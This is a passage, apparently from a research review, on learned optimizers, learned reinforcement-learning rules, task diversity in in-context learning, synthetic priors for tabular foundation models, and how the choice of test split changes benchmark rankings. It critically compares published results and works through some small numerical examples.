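Much of Celo2's performance also comes from hand-designed parts. It uses AdamW for some of the weights, a standard learning-rate schedule and Muon's orthogonalisation. On the 124-million-parameter model, its best variant ended with a validation loss of 3.35588, compared with 3.35636 for Muon. The two differ only in that Celo2 orthogonalises a learned update and Muon orthogonalises a running average of gradients, so the learned part made almost no difference to the final loss at that scale.

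Experiments on the 30-million-parameter model show how much meta-training mattered. The researchers used a simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalization and tuned the step size each time. The validation loss was 3.81 with the full recipe, 3.96 without normalization, and 4.42 without task augmentation. Adding normalization only after meta-training gave 3.99, slightly worse than leaving it out, so the rule has to learn with the same normalization it will use later.

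A July 2026 follow-up by Huang, Thérien and colleagues, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, changed which parts of a training run the optimizer practises on. When every inner run starts from random weights, meta-training spends much of its compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Huang and colleagues instead saved the point in each run where the loss was lowest and restarted many later runs from there. Early in meta-training, they also taught the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one. For Celo2, that was Muon.

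With less than 7 GPU-hours on the same four datasets, this version of Celo2 beat tuned AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss, so testing only the two smaller models would have given a different winner.

### An optimizer that recombines old gradients

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, limit what the optimizer can do even further. Their October 2026 optimizer stores averages of past gradients from separate stretches of the run, and the update for a group of at most 256 weights is

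Δθ = −Σ α(h) · S(h),

where S(h) is the average gradient for stretch h. The learned part, a network with 37,389 parameters, only predicts the coefficients α(h). Every update is therefore a weighted sum of directions that the gradients have already taken. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four tiny networks with at most 8,450 parameters, in runs of 160 steps.

The researchers compared the new optimizer with other learned optimizers on 12 tasks: two small language models, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, and nine combinations of a graph network and a dataset. No optimizer did best on every task. The new one had the lowest loss on one language model, provided that Adam trained the input and output layers, and VeLO had the lowest on the other. VeLO also did best on the vision transformer, with 35.2% accuracy compared with 31.2%. On the graph tasks, the new optimizer and Thérien and colleagues'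 optimizer were nearly tied, with averages of 76.44% and 76.43%.

Choi and colleagues report that their optimizer improves on Adam with fixed settings by an average of 5.3% across the 12 tasks, compared with 4.5% for VeLO. Nine of the 12 are graph tasks. If language, vision and graphs were weighted equally, the published results would give averages of 10.0% for their optimizer and 12.3% for VeLO, and the ranking would reverse.

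This reversal comes from VeLO's large advantage on the single vision task, which was closer to VeLO's meta-training tasks than to the new optimizer's. VeLO's meta-training had included vision transformers and, as Rezk and colleagues report, CIFAR-100. The only vision transformer in the new optimizer's meta-training was a one-block model on CIFAR-10. Researchers who reuse a published optimizer can't easily hold out the same task families for every optimizer they compare.

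Celo2 came last overall, 6.0% behind Adam, but its step size probably explains much of this. On the vision and graph tasks, Choi and colleagues ran it at a constant step size of 0.001 without searching for a better one. That is the highest value Celo2's developers had tried, and about 22 times the value they found best for their own vision transformer. The comparison is a fair test of what a user gets without tuning, but it is weak evidence about the quality of Celo2's update rule.

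Conventional optimizers did much better once the researchers tuned them. AdamW then reached 33.5% on the vision transformer, ahead of the new optimizer's 31.2%, and tuned AdEMAMix beat it on one language model. The 17 runs in the AdamW search took 7.52 GPU-hours, almost nine times as long as meta-training the new optimizer. Someone training many models could save that time on each one, but the search would be worth running for a single important model. Learning-rate decay, which the tuned baselines didn't use, might have improved them further.

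The evidence that the optimizer also works on large models is weaker. On BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, it tied with Adam at a loss of 7.41. The tie means little because neither optimizer seems to have trained BERT-Base well. A version of the model about 25 times smaller reached a loss of 3.46.

### Learning which optimizer to use

A system can also learn when to use existing update rules instead of learning a new one. Van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, trained a policy that repeatedly picks one of four optimizers and decides how long to run it. Two of the optimizers, L-BFGS and Rprop, use gradients, and the other two are evolutionary methods that use only the function's values. When the policy switches, the new optimizer starts from the best solution found so far, with a similar step size.

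The possible gain from such a policy depends on the mix of tasks. In the earlier example, method A scores 90% on family X and 50% on family Y, while B scores 75% on both. If the families are equally common, using the better method for each family averages 82.5%, compared with 75% for B alone. If every task is from X, the policy can only match the 90% that A scores alone.

Van der Schelling and colleagues selected their 100 training functions and four optimizers together to make this gap as large as possible. On 100 held-out functions, the policy reached more targets than any of the four optimizers at all but the smallest budgets. It also beat a random schedule, so the gain didn't come from switching alone. This is a fair test of whether the policy learned to choose, but a favourable one, because the researchers had picked a distribution on which choosing helps.

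The policy's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On a benchmark suite from 2005, where the gap is also large, it overtook all four optimizers, but only late in the run. On suites from 2013 and 2017, where the gap is small, it did no better than the random schedule, which was close to the best single optimizer.

The researchers also tested the policy on three families of problems absent from training. On simple convex functions, it correctly used L-BFGS throughout. When training a small neural network, it first chose a poor optimizer but recovered. When tuning the settings of Adam for a small classifier, it was faster than any single optimizer. The policy transferred fairly well to new families, but it can't use a new optimizer without being retrained from scratch, because it can choose only among the original four.

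### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trying actions, and its data change as its behaviour changes. This makes reinforcement learning a hard test for optimizers that were meta-trained only on fixed datasets. Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. With one training method, the robot learned to walk but earned much less reward than with Adam, and with another it learned only to stand still. Celo2, whose meta-training also included no reinforcement learning, did about as well as tuned AdamW on three Atari games, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score. Here too, the researchers tuned Celo2's step size for each game.

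Learning the reinforcement-learning rule itself is a more ambitious goal. In the inner loop, agents use the rule to learn in their environments, and the outer loop changes the rule to increase their rewards. P is then a distribution over environments. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a rule that Google DeepMind discovered in this way. The version discovered using 57 Atari games did better on those games than any existing rule. New agents had to learn each game from scratch, but the outer loop had already fitted the rule to these games.

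The results on other environments are stronger evidence of generality. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, the rule beat existing methods even though it was discovered without using any of these games. It also did well on Crafter, a survival game, and on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. All of these games have a limited set of possible actions, so the results don't show whether the rule would work for tasks such as controlling a robot's joints.

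A second version of the rule was learned from 103 environments, which added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks to the Atari games. It did about as well as the first version on Atari and better on several other benchmarks, including Crafter. Unlike the first version's score, its ProcGen score does not measure transfer to an unseen family of tasks, because its training included ProcGen. In another comparison, a rule discovered on simple grid worlds did much worse than the one from Atari, which suggests that the complexity of the environments matters as well as their number.

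The best way to search for such rules may also depend on the rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie et al., 2025) compares approaches such as evolving a neural network and asking a language model to write the rule as code, and gives separate guidelines for different cases.

### Variety, amount or design

The amount of meta-training can't be the main explanation for transfer. The optimizers that carried over to language models in 2026 needed very little of it:

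| Optimizer | Meta-training compute | Meta-training tasks | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | about 4,000 TPU-months | thousands, from many families | number of steps |
| Celo | 24 GPU-hours | four tiny image tasks | number of steps |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | the same four | step size, schedule, weight decay |
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | 0.87 GPU-hours | four tiny classification tasks | which layers Adam trains in language models |

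The best-controlled evidence suggests that design matters. Thérien and colleagues improved their results a great deal by using µP, with the same tasks and compute. Celo went from worse than tuned Adam to clearly better when its two parts were trained separately. A good design can make a difference between tasks irrelevant. Dividing by m does this for width, and normalization does it for the scale of the network's output. Letting the user set the step size also works, but only if the user has time to search for a good value.

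Task variety still matters. Removing task augmentation hurt Celo2 more than removing normalization did, and augmentation is an easy way to add variety. It works because it varies how strongly a network responds to a step of a given size, which differs between small and large tasks. Adding another thousand image datasets with the same sensitivity might help much less. VeLO's win on the vision transformer also suggests that real variety helps on the task families it covers, and DiscoRL's results suggest the same for reinforcement learning.

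Celo2 and VeLO differ in design, tasks and tuning, so comparing them can't show which of these causes any difference in performance. A more informative experiment would meta-train Celo2's rule on VeLO's tasks and compare it with the original Celo2, using the same step-size search for both. Moudgil and colleagues expect that further meta-training on language modelling could improve Celo2, but left this to future work.

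## Models that learn from examples in their input

In-context learning leaves a network's weights fixed, whereas a learned optimizer changes them for every new task. What a model can learn in context depends on the tasks it was trained on. Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, so most experiments use small Transformers trained from scratch on simulated problems, where the researchers know the task distribution P exactly.

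### Pretraining as a prior over tasks

In the usual setup, researchers draw a task from P, generate pairs (x, y) from it, and train the model to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The next sequence uses a newly drawn task. Take one particular context, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the next y over all the tasks and noise that could have produced it. A model that predicts a then has an expected squared error of

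v + (a − m)²,

so the best prediction is m. This mean weights each task by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its weight in P times the probability that it would produce the examples in the context. A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore perform Bayesian inference with P as its prior, though nobody programmed it to. Models that output probabilities behave similarly. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, explain that training on log loss, which penalises low probabilities for what actually occurs, leads ideally to the full posterior predictive distribution and not just its mean.

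In linear regression, each task is a vector of weights w, and y = w · x plus noise with variance σ². If P is a finite list of equally common vectors, the ideal prediction uses a weighted average of the list:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Vectors that fit the examples well get most of the weight. If P is instead a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, the ideal is ridge regression:

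ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs. This is ordinary least squares with a pull towards zero that matters less as examples accumulate.

The two differ a lot on tasks outside the list. Suppose there is a single weight, σ² = 1, and the list contains only the weights 1 and 3. Every example has x = 1, and the noise happens to be zero.

| True weight | Examples | Estimate from the list | Ridge estimate |
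|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in the list) | 1 | 2.76 | 1.50 |
| 3 (in the list) | 9 | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| 5 (not in the list) | 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 (not in the list) | 9 | 3.00 | 4.50 |

The estimate from the list is better on the task the list contains, but it can never exceed 3, however many examples it receives. Ridge regression learns more slowly, but with enough examples its estimate gets as close to 5 as we like.

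### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested which of these two solutions a Transformer learns. They drew a list of weight vectors from a Gaussian in eight dimensions, trained only on tasks from that list, and varied its length. Every model received about 128 million training sequences of up to 16 examples each. The weighted average was the ideal solution for the training loss for every list length.

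With up to about 64 training tasks, the model matched the weighted average, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, the model's predictions moved towards ridge regression much faster than the weighted average did. The model became far better than the weighted average on new tasks, and slightly worse than it could have been on the training tasks.

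The threshold lay between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, or roughly 16,000 and 33,000. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the model towards the weighted average below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, where the model got better at tasks outside its training set. It could learn these new tasks because it did not fit its training objective perfectly. One plausible reason is the bias towards simple solutions that Goldblum and colleagues measured, since ridge regression is a single short procedure and the weighted average requires storing thousands of vectors.

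Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same Gaussian as the old ones, so their experiment shows generalisation from a sample of tasks to the distribution those tasks came from, as in Baxter's theory. They describe the new tasks as fundamentally different from the old ones, which is a little strong.

The threshold rose with the number of dimensions and the size of the model, and fell with stronger weight decay. A smaller Transformer had a threshold of around 2,900 tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes an explanation with two thresholds. The first arises because the general solution takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are, while memorising takes longer as their number grows. In a short run with many tasks, memorisation therefore comes too late. The second probably comes from the model's limited capacity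 to store and retrieve tasks, which matters even in a long run.

If training time is the limit, further training on the same tasks can destroy the ability to learn new ones. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives this pattern in a simplified model of documents with hidden topics. With enough topics, the in-context solution appears first and later gives way to a specialised one. The in-context solution lasts longer when there are more topics. A statement about whether a model can learn new tasks in context therefore needs to specify the length of training as well as P.

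Two different priors can lead to identical average predictions, so Aswadi and colleagues checked that these effects are not artefacts of comparing predictions. They had the trained model generate long sequences from an empty prompt and calculated which task each sequence implied. For example, a model trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases generated sequences whose shares of heads were also spread roughly evenly. Using this more direct measure of a model's prior, they found both the threshold and the later loss of generality in regression, draws from urns, and Markov chains, where each symbol depends on the one before.

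More varied training may not always reduce accuracy on the training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that it improved accuracy on new tasks for both learners tested. The kernel learner, whose features are fixed in advance, lost some accuracy on the training tasks, but for the learner that forms its own features, the main effect was the improvement on new tasks.

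### When training and test tasks vary in different directions

In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, tasks varied equally in every direction. In real tasks, some features matter often and others hardly ever do. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error when tasks vary unequally, using a simplified Transformer with linear attention in the limit of many dimensions. The error is the sum of two terms. The first doesn't depend on which directions the test tasks use. The second measures misalignment, and it is large when test tasks vary mostly in directions in which training tasks varied little.

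A cruder measure is enough to show the idea. It divides the variance of the test tasks by that of the training tasks in each direction, then averages the ratios. If the training variances are 1.8 and 0.2 in two directions, test tasks with the same variances score 1. Swapping the test variances raises the score to 4.6, although the total variance hasn't changed. Putting all of the test variance in the first direction gives a score of 0.56, which is better than a perfect match. Letey and colleagues prove a similar result for their own measure. With enough training data, and for a fixed training distribution and total test variance, the easiest test tasks all lie along the direction in which the training tasks vary most.

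They then trained a two-layer Transformer with standard attention and changed the test distribution. Their measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the test errors, where 1 is perfect. But the crude ratio reached 0.96, so the experiment is much better evidence that alignment matters than that this exact formula is needed.

In the solvable model, adding different training tasks can raise the error when the test tasks lie in a direction that is weak in training. Training on the test distribution is also not always best. With few training tasks, the model does better if training concentrates more heavily on the main directions than the test does, because learning a few directions well reduces the error more than learning many badly. This advantage fades as the number of training tasks grows, and too much concentration is harmful.

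The threshold seems to persist when tasks are structured, at least in simplified models. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2025) studies tasks that all lie in a few shared directions. The paper reports a sharp transition in the error on new data, and the structure of the tasks determines where it occurs. Letey and colleagues also describe a generalised version of the transition but leave most of its analysis to future work.

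### Tasks that never occurred in training

Alignment measures assume that training tasks vary at least a little in every direction that matters. If the target contains tasks with zero weight in training, Ma and colleagues' guarantee, described earlier, gives an infinite bound. Models may still succeed on such tasks, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used weight vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. They trained Transformers only on vectors within a certain angle of a fixed pole, then tested the models on the whole sphere. When the angle was below about 120°, the models did well inside the training region and badly outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including at the point opposite the pole. With noisy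 data, the transition moved to about 135°.

The ideal Bayesian predictor for the training region can't generalise beyond it, because its estimate never leaves the region. As in the earlier experiments, the Transformer generalises because it doesn't fully learn the training prior. A narrower prior also has advantages, since models trained on small regions beat ordinary least squares on tasks from those regions when given only a few examples.

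The result is less dramatic than the angle of 120° suggests, because a region of that size already covers about 94% of the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. A region of 135° covers more than 99%. The tasks left out of training would therefore be rare if tasks were spread evenly over the sphere, although the furthest were 60° from any training task. Models trained within 45° of the pole, which is less than 1% of the surface, showed some ability outside their region but didn't come close to the general solution.

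Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models, each on between 4 and 2,048 tasks drawn from regions of different sizes. Some models only memorised their tasks, some handled new tasks from the training region, and some handled new tasks from the whole sphere. The number of tasks and their variety are therefore separate requirements.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves when a model with one layer of linear attention can learn unseen tasks. For example, y might depend only on input A in half of the training tasks and only on input B in the other half. A task in which y depends on both never appears in training, but with enough examples in the prompt, the best linear-attention model still predicts y as well as the noise allows. More generally, it can learn every task whose weight vector is a combination of the training tasks'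 weight vectors.

If a test task also depends on some input C that never mattered in training, the model ignores C. For test tasks that lie in q dimensions tilted by an angle θ away from the training tasks, the error with long prompts is

q · sin²θ + σ².

With q = 12 and θ = 30°, the prediction error is 3 above the noise. At 90° it is 12 above the noise, the same as always predicting zero. A small GPT-2 model showed the same pattern in both cases.

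This seems to conflict with Goddard and colleagues' results. Vectors from even a small region around the pole can be combined to give any other vector, so by Kwon and colleagues' rule every model should have succeeded. The likely explanation is that a layer of linear attention can learn which directions matter but cannot represent a boundary within them. A deeper Transformer is more flexible and does learn the boundary when its training distribution is narrow enough, which makes it worse than the linear model on unseen tasks.

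The clearest failures come from older work. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained Transformers on mixtures of function families. A model trained half on linear functions that used all 20 inputs and half on ones that used only two did about as well on each family as a model trained only on that family. It had learned to identify the family from the examples. A model trained on only one of these families did badly on the other, although both are linear.

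A model trained on straight lines and sine waves could predict either one well from examples in its input. When the examples came from a weighted sum of the two, its predictions were erratic unless the line or the wave dominated. Models trained on sine waves with frequencies mostly near 1 also did much worse at high or low frequencies that almost never appeared in training. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning depends more on whether training covered the relevant functions than on any general ability to extrapolate.

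Later work narrows that conclusion. When Kwon and colleagues add two linear training tasks together, the result is another linear function, so the procedure that solved the old tasks also solves the new one. Adding a line to a wave, however, creates a task that needs a procedure neither family required. Least squares also works for new tasks whose weight vectors are far from the training region. So for an unseen task, how much weight it had in training matters less than whether a method the model has already learned would solve it.

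That is still hard to judge in advance, since nobody knew before the experiments that 45° would be too narrow and 120° wide enough. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in nonlinear regression, so the effect isn't limited to linear problems. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) extends the idea to generating data. Its model received points along a curve shaped like a smiling mouth and generated new points along it, though that curve had never appeared in training. The evidence for language is less encouraging. Kwon and colleagues cite recent tests in which in-context learning generally worked only on language data like the training data.

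### Tabular models trained on synthetic tables

Models built deliberately on this principle are used in practice mainly to predict a column of a table, such as which customers will leave. A prior-data fitted network is a Transformer whose developers define P themselves by writing a program that generates artificial tables. TabPFN is the best-known example.

The developers decide how the program makes a table. Typically, it draws a random graph of which variables influence which, assigns a function to each link, and then sets how the resulting values appear in the table (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026, *Beyond Foundation Models*). One variable becomes the label to predict. The program hides the labels of some rows, and the Transformer predicts them from the rest of the table. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the error and continues with thousands or millions of other tables.

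To use the finished model, someone gives it a real table with known labels and some new rows. It returns probabilities for the new labels in a single pass, with no training on the real table. In the ideal case, the probability of label y for a row x, given the labelled rows D, is

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, θ) · P(θ | D),

where the sum covers every mechanism θ that the program can produce.

The weights in the program therefore affect every prediction. Suppose 90% of the artificial tables follow smooth functions and 10% follow step-like rules, and the rows of a real table are 20 times as probable under step-like rules as under smooth functions. The posterior probability of step-like rules is then 2 / (2 + 0.9) = 69%. It would be 95% if both kinds had been equally common in training, and zero if step-like rules had never occurred.

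In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, Rezaee (2026) points out that TabPFN's inductive bias comes mainly from these synthetic tasks and not from an architecture built for tables. Developers have steadily widened the range of tasks. The earliest generators used small neural networks as their functions, and later versions added decision trees, Gaussian processes and polynomials. But new models usually changed the architecture, the amount of training and the synthetic tasks at once, which made it impossible to tell how much the tasks contributed.

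### Changing only the synthetic tasks

In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) varied only the generator of the synthetic training tables. They trained nanoTabPFN, a small version of TabPFN, on 40,000 tables at a time, with the same architecture, optimizer and number of steps. They compared three published generators with nine versions of their own, called O'PRIOR.

O'PRIOR has several parts that can be switched on separately. The basic version uses one of five families of mechanisms for each table, and the hybrid version combines several families within a table. A "realism" stage adds missing values, extreme values and wrong labels. A "shift" stage makes the hidden rows differ from the labelled ones, for instance by adding a column that predicts the label in the labelled rows but is misleading in the hidden ones. The full version also starts with easy tables and moves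 on to harder ones.

The test used real datasets, 21 from the TabArena benchmark and 31 from OpenML-CC18. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). For two classes, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Synthetic tasks used in training | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 0.576 | 0.519 |
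| TabICL v1 | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICL v2 | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| O'PRIOR, basic | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| O'PRIOR, hybrid | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| O'PRIOR, basic and hybrid | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Basic with strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Basic with shift | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Basic and hybrid with strong realism | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| Basic and hybrid with shift | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| Full O'PRIOR | 0.819 | 0.825 |

The same network, with the same amount of training, was anywhere from little better than guessing to quite useful, depending only on the synthetic tasks. Most of the improvement came from more varied mechanisms.

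Bouadi and colleagues also state that realism and shift each contribute independently, but the table supports this only for the basic version. Once the hybrid tables were included, adding either stage lowered both scores, and the full version did worse on both benchmarks than basic and hybrid tables alone. They attribute this to the short training and expect the more complicated versions to do better with a larger training budget, but they didn't test this. The shift stage may also be more useful than these results suggest, because it prepares a model for test rows that differ from the labelled ones, and neither benchmark focuses on such cases.

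The researchers who designed O'PRIOR also ran the tests comparing it with other people's generators. Fixing the architecture and budget removed many ways to favour their own method, but they still had to choose the budget, and a second experiment suggests that this choice mattered a great deal.

### Which generator is best depends on the dataset and the average

Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*, also trained nanoTabPFN on data from different generators and tested it on 16 smaller datasets from TabArena. Their 11 sources of tasks did not include O'PRIOR. They used 250,000 tables and 250,000 training steps, while Bouadi and colleagues trained their models for 10,000 steps with four tables per step.

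| Source of training tasks | Mean AUC | Datasets won | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICL | 0.866 | 5 | 2.94 |
| TabICL, mixed mechanisms | 0.865 | 4 | 2.69 |
| TabICL, neural networks only | 0.864 | 2 | 3.50 |
| TabPFN v1, mixed functions | 0.857 | 0 | 5.50 |
| TabForestPFN, forests | 0.855 | 4 | 5.50 |
| TabICL, trees only | 0.836 | 1 | 6.88 |
| Real tables, random column as label | 0.844 | 0 | 7.31 |
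| Real tables, original label | 0.781 | 0 | 10.19 |

Training on TabPFN v1's tasks gave a score of 0.857 here, less than 0.01 behind the leader, compared with 0.576 in the other experiment. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the datasets and the sizes of the synthetic tables also differed. Still, the most likely explanation is that much of O'PRIOR's large lead arose because models learned faster from its tasks, and that the lead would shrink with longer training. Training the hybrid version for 250,000 steps alongside the others would show whether this is right.

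No generator was best by every criterion. TICL had the highest mean and won the most datasets, while TabICL's mixed version had the best average rank. The forest generator won four datasets, as many as TabICL's mixed version, but it did much worse on some others, so its average rank was only 5.50. The choice of generator made a large difference on the MIC dataset and little on qsar-biodeg. Türkmen and colleagues caution that many of the differences are small, and a gap of 0.001 between the top two on 16 datasets is too small to justify preferring either.

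The worst tasks came from real tables. The researchers built these sources themselves, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias towards their own work. The mean AUC was 0.781 when each real table always had its original label column, and 0.844 when a random column was chosen as the label each time. Choosing at random let the same table supply many different prediction problems. Türkmen and colleagues think this greater variety explains the improvement, and that explanation fits the experiments on linear regression.

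Resemblance to real data was a poor guide to quality. The two sources built from real tables had similar summary statistics but very different results. A generator based on nearest neighbours produced some of the least realistic tables and still reached 0.846. Bouadi and colleagues report that O'PRIOR's tables resemble four real datasets slightly more closely than TabICL v2's do, mainly because the correlations between columns are more realistic. Given Türkmen and colleagues' results, this resemblance is weak evidence of how well a model trained on O'PRIOR's tables will predict.

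Some kinds of resemblance may matter more than others. In a smaller test of four table sizes, Türkmen and colleagues got the best results from tables with 10 columns and 500 rows, whose proportions were closest to those of the test datasets. But these tables also had the most rows, which could explain the result just as well.

The choice of synthetic tasks matters less when a model can learn its weights from the real table. Chistyakov and colleagues used synthetic tables only to choose hyperparameters for conventional methods, which then trained from scratch on each real dataset. They tried 4,000 hyperparameter settings on 4,000 tables from TabICL v2's generator and kept a small set that worked well together. Each real dataset was more useful than a synthetic one, but with a large enough computing budget, the settings chosen on synthetic tables beat those chosen on 182 real tables.

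In that experiment, even TabPFN v1's old generator was competitive with TabICL v2's. A poor generator could only lead to poor settings, and the method still fitted its weights to the real data. A prior-data fitted network can't compensate for a poor generator this way, because everything it does with a real table comes from what it learned on artificial ones.

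## How the choice of test split changes which method wins

Researchers usually test a tabular model on rows held out at random from a table. This split matches some uses of a model well and others badly, and a different split can change which method performs best.

*Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two analysts, Alice and Bob, who have the same table of transactions. Alice wants to know which past transactions were fraudulent, so that investigators can follow them up. The transactions she has to label come from the same historical pool as those with known labels, so she should use a random split. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen. All the transactions he has to judge come later than his training data, so he should train on earlier rows and test on later ones, because a random split would lead him to overrate models that exploit information from the future. Alice would underrate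 her model if she split by time, since the test would include changes over time that she doesn't face. Alice and Bob may need different models because their target distributions differ.

### What each split withholds

A random split requires the rows to be exchangeable, meaning that it makes no statistical difference which rows end up in the test set. The rows don't have to be independent, even though such tasks are usually called IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Alice can use a random split even if many of her transactions come from the same customers.

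In a temporal split, every test row is later than every training row. In a grouped split, all rows from the same group, such as a patient or a hospital, go into either the training set or the test set, so the test set contains only groups that are absent from the training data.

Leakage occurs when a test gives a model information that it won't have in use. Suppose a table has five rows for each patient, all with the same diagnosis. Method A recognises individual patients. It is always right about patients in its training data and right 60% of the time about others. Method B doesn't use the patient's identity and is right 80% of the time. If a random split holds out a third of the rows, about 99% of the test rows have at least one other row from the same patient in the training data, so A scores 99.5% and B scores 80%. With a grouped split, which keeps all of a patient's rows together in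 either the training data or the test data, A scores 60% and B still scores 80%. B is better for a hospital that wants to diagnose new patients. If the hospital only wants to fill in missing diagnoses for patients already in the table, A is better and the random split involves no leakage.

*Beyond IID* compared how methods rank under random and grouped splits on two datasets that need grouped splits. On musk, a chemistry dataset, almost every model had zero error under the random split. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.60 on musk and 0.49 on the other dataset. Ignoring ties, about a fifth of all pairs of methods changed order on musk and about a quarter did on the other dataset. Two datasets are too few to show how common such changes are, but these changes are large enough to make a ranking from the wrong split unreliable.

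Leakage through time is less obvious. When the relation between inputs and labels drifts, a random split lets a model learn from rows dated just before and just after each test row. With a temporal split, the most similar training rows may be out of date. *TabDivER* (2026) describes this problem for systems that select similar rows as examples for a tabular model. Selecting more diverse rows raised the accuracy of TabPFN v2 on six datasets with temporal splits, but only from 0.844 to 0.850.

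Each split withholds only one kind of information. A temporal split can leave the same customers in both the training and test sets, and a grouped split can mix earlier and later rows. Bob's test would therefore still be too easy if most of his future transactions came from new customers.

### BeyondArena

A harder split changes which method wins only if it hurts some methods more than others. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), every model tested did worse under distribution shift, with drops of 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the kind of shift. Tabular foundation models are pretrained models like TabPFN. Comparing them with conventional methods under each kind of split requires a larger and more varied benchmark.

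*Beyond IID* introduced the benchmark BeyondArena in June 2026. The researchers collected 1,128 datasets and kept 142, mostly rejecting duplicates and tables that didn't come from a real prediction problem. They chose each dataset's split according to its original use, which resulted in 103 random, 21 temporal and 18 grouped splits. Random splits therefore make up 73% of the weight in an average over all 142 datasets.

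The study compared 11 models. Three were foundation models, used without tuning. The other eight included a linear model, decision-tree methods such as CatBoost and XGBoost, and the neural networks RealMLP and TabM. Each of these eight was tried with 25 random settings per dataset and as an ensemble combining several settings. When tuning for grouped or temporal tasks, the study split the validation data in the same way as the test data, because random validation splits led to worse choices in almost all cases.

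The overall results are Elo ratings, which summarise how often each method beats the others. XGBoost with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

| Model | Default settings | Tuned, with an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1,056 | 1,283 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1,224 | – |
| TabM | 1,111 | 1,212 |
| CatBoost | 1,139 | 1,208 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,205 | – |
| XGBoost | 1,000 | 1,138 |

RealMLP leads TabPFN-2.6 by 59 Elo points, which on the usual scale means it wins about 58% of their comparisons. RealMLP needed roughly 50 times as much training time, and without tuning it was far behind. The order reverses when the methods are ranked by their average shortfall from the best method on each dataset. TabPFN-2.6 had the smallest, at 9.6%, compared with 10.3% for RealMLP.

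Within each subset of datasets, the method with the best average rank was:

| Subset | Datasets | Best average rank | Pairs of methods that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 103 | TabICLv2 | 75.5% |
| Temporal split | 21 | RealMLP | 43.9% |
| Grouped split | 18 | RealMLP | 5.1% |
| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | 46.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | 61.0% |
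| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP | 55.8% |
| More than 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP | 55.8% |

Foundation models led on small tables and random splits, and a tuned neural network led on the rest. Tuned tree methods beat the foundation models on many large tables. CatBoost had the best average rank on tables with a column that had more than 50 categories. The ranking for grouped data is very uncertain because only 18 of the 351 pairs of methods differed significantly on grouped data.

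Even among tasks with random splits, the winner depended on the datasets. On 49 datasets from the older TabArena benchmark, the foundation models were clearly ahead. On 20 new datasets that met TabArena's criteria for size and split, RealMLP beat them. The researchers point out that several of the new tables are larger or wider, or have columns with many categories. They had also picked models that did well on TabArena, which may have contributed to the difference.

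### Separating the split from the size of the table

The temporal datasets are also much larger than the others. Twelve of the 21 (57%) have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the remaining datasets. A foundation model that performs poorly on large tables would therefore score poorly on the temporal datasets even if time had no effect on its performance.

To separate these effects, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset from the dataset's properties. The figures below are the number of places lost, out of 28.

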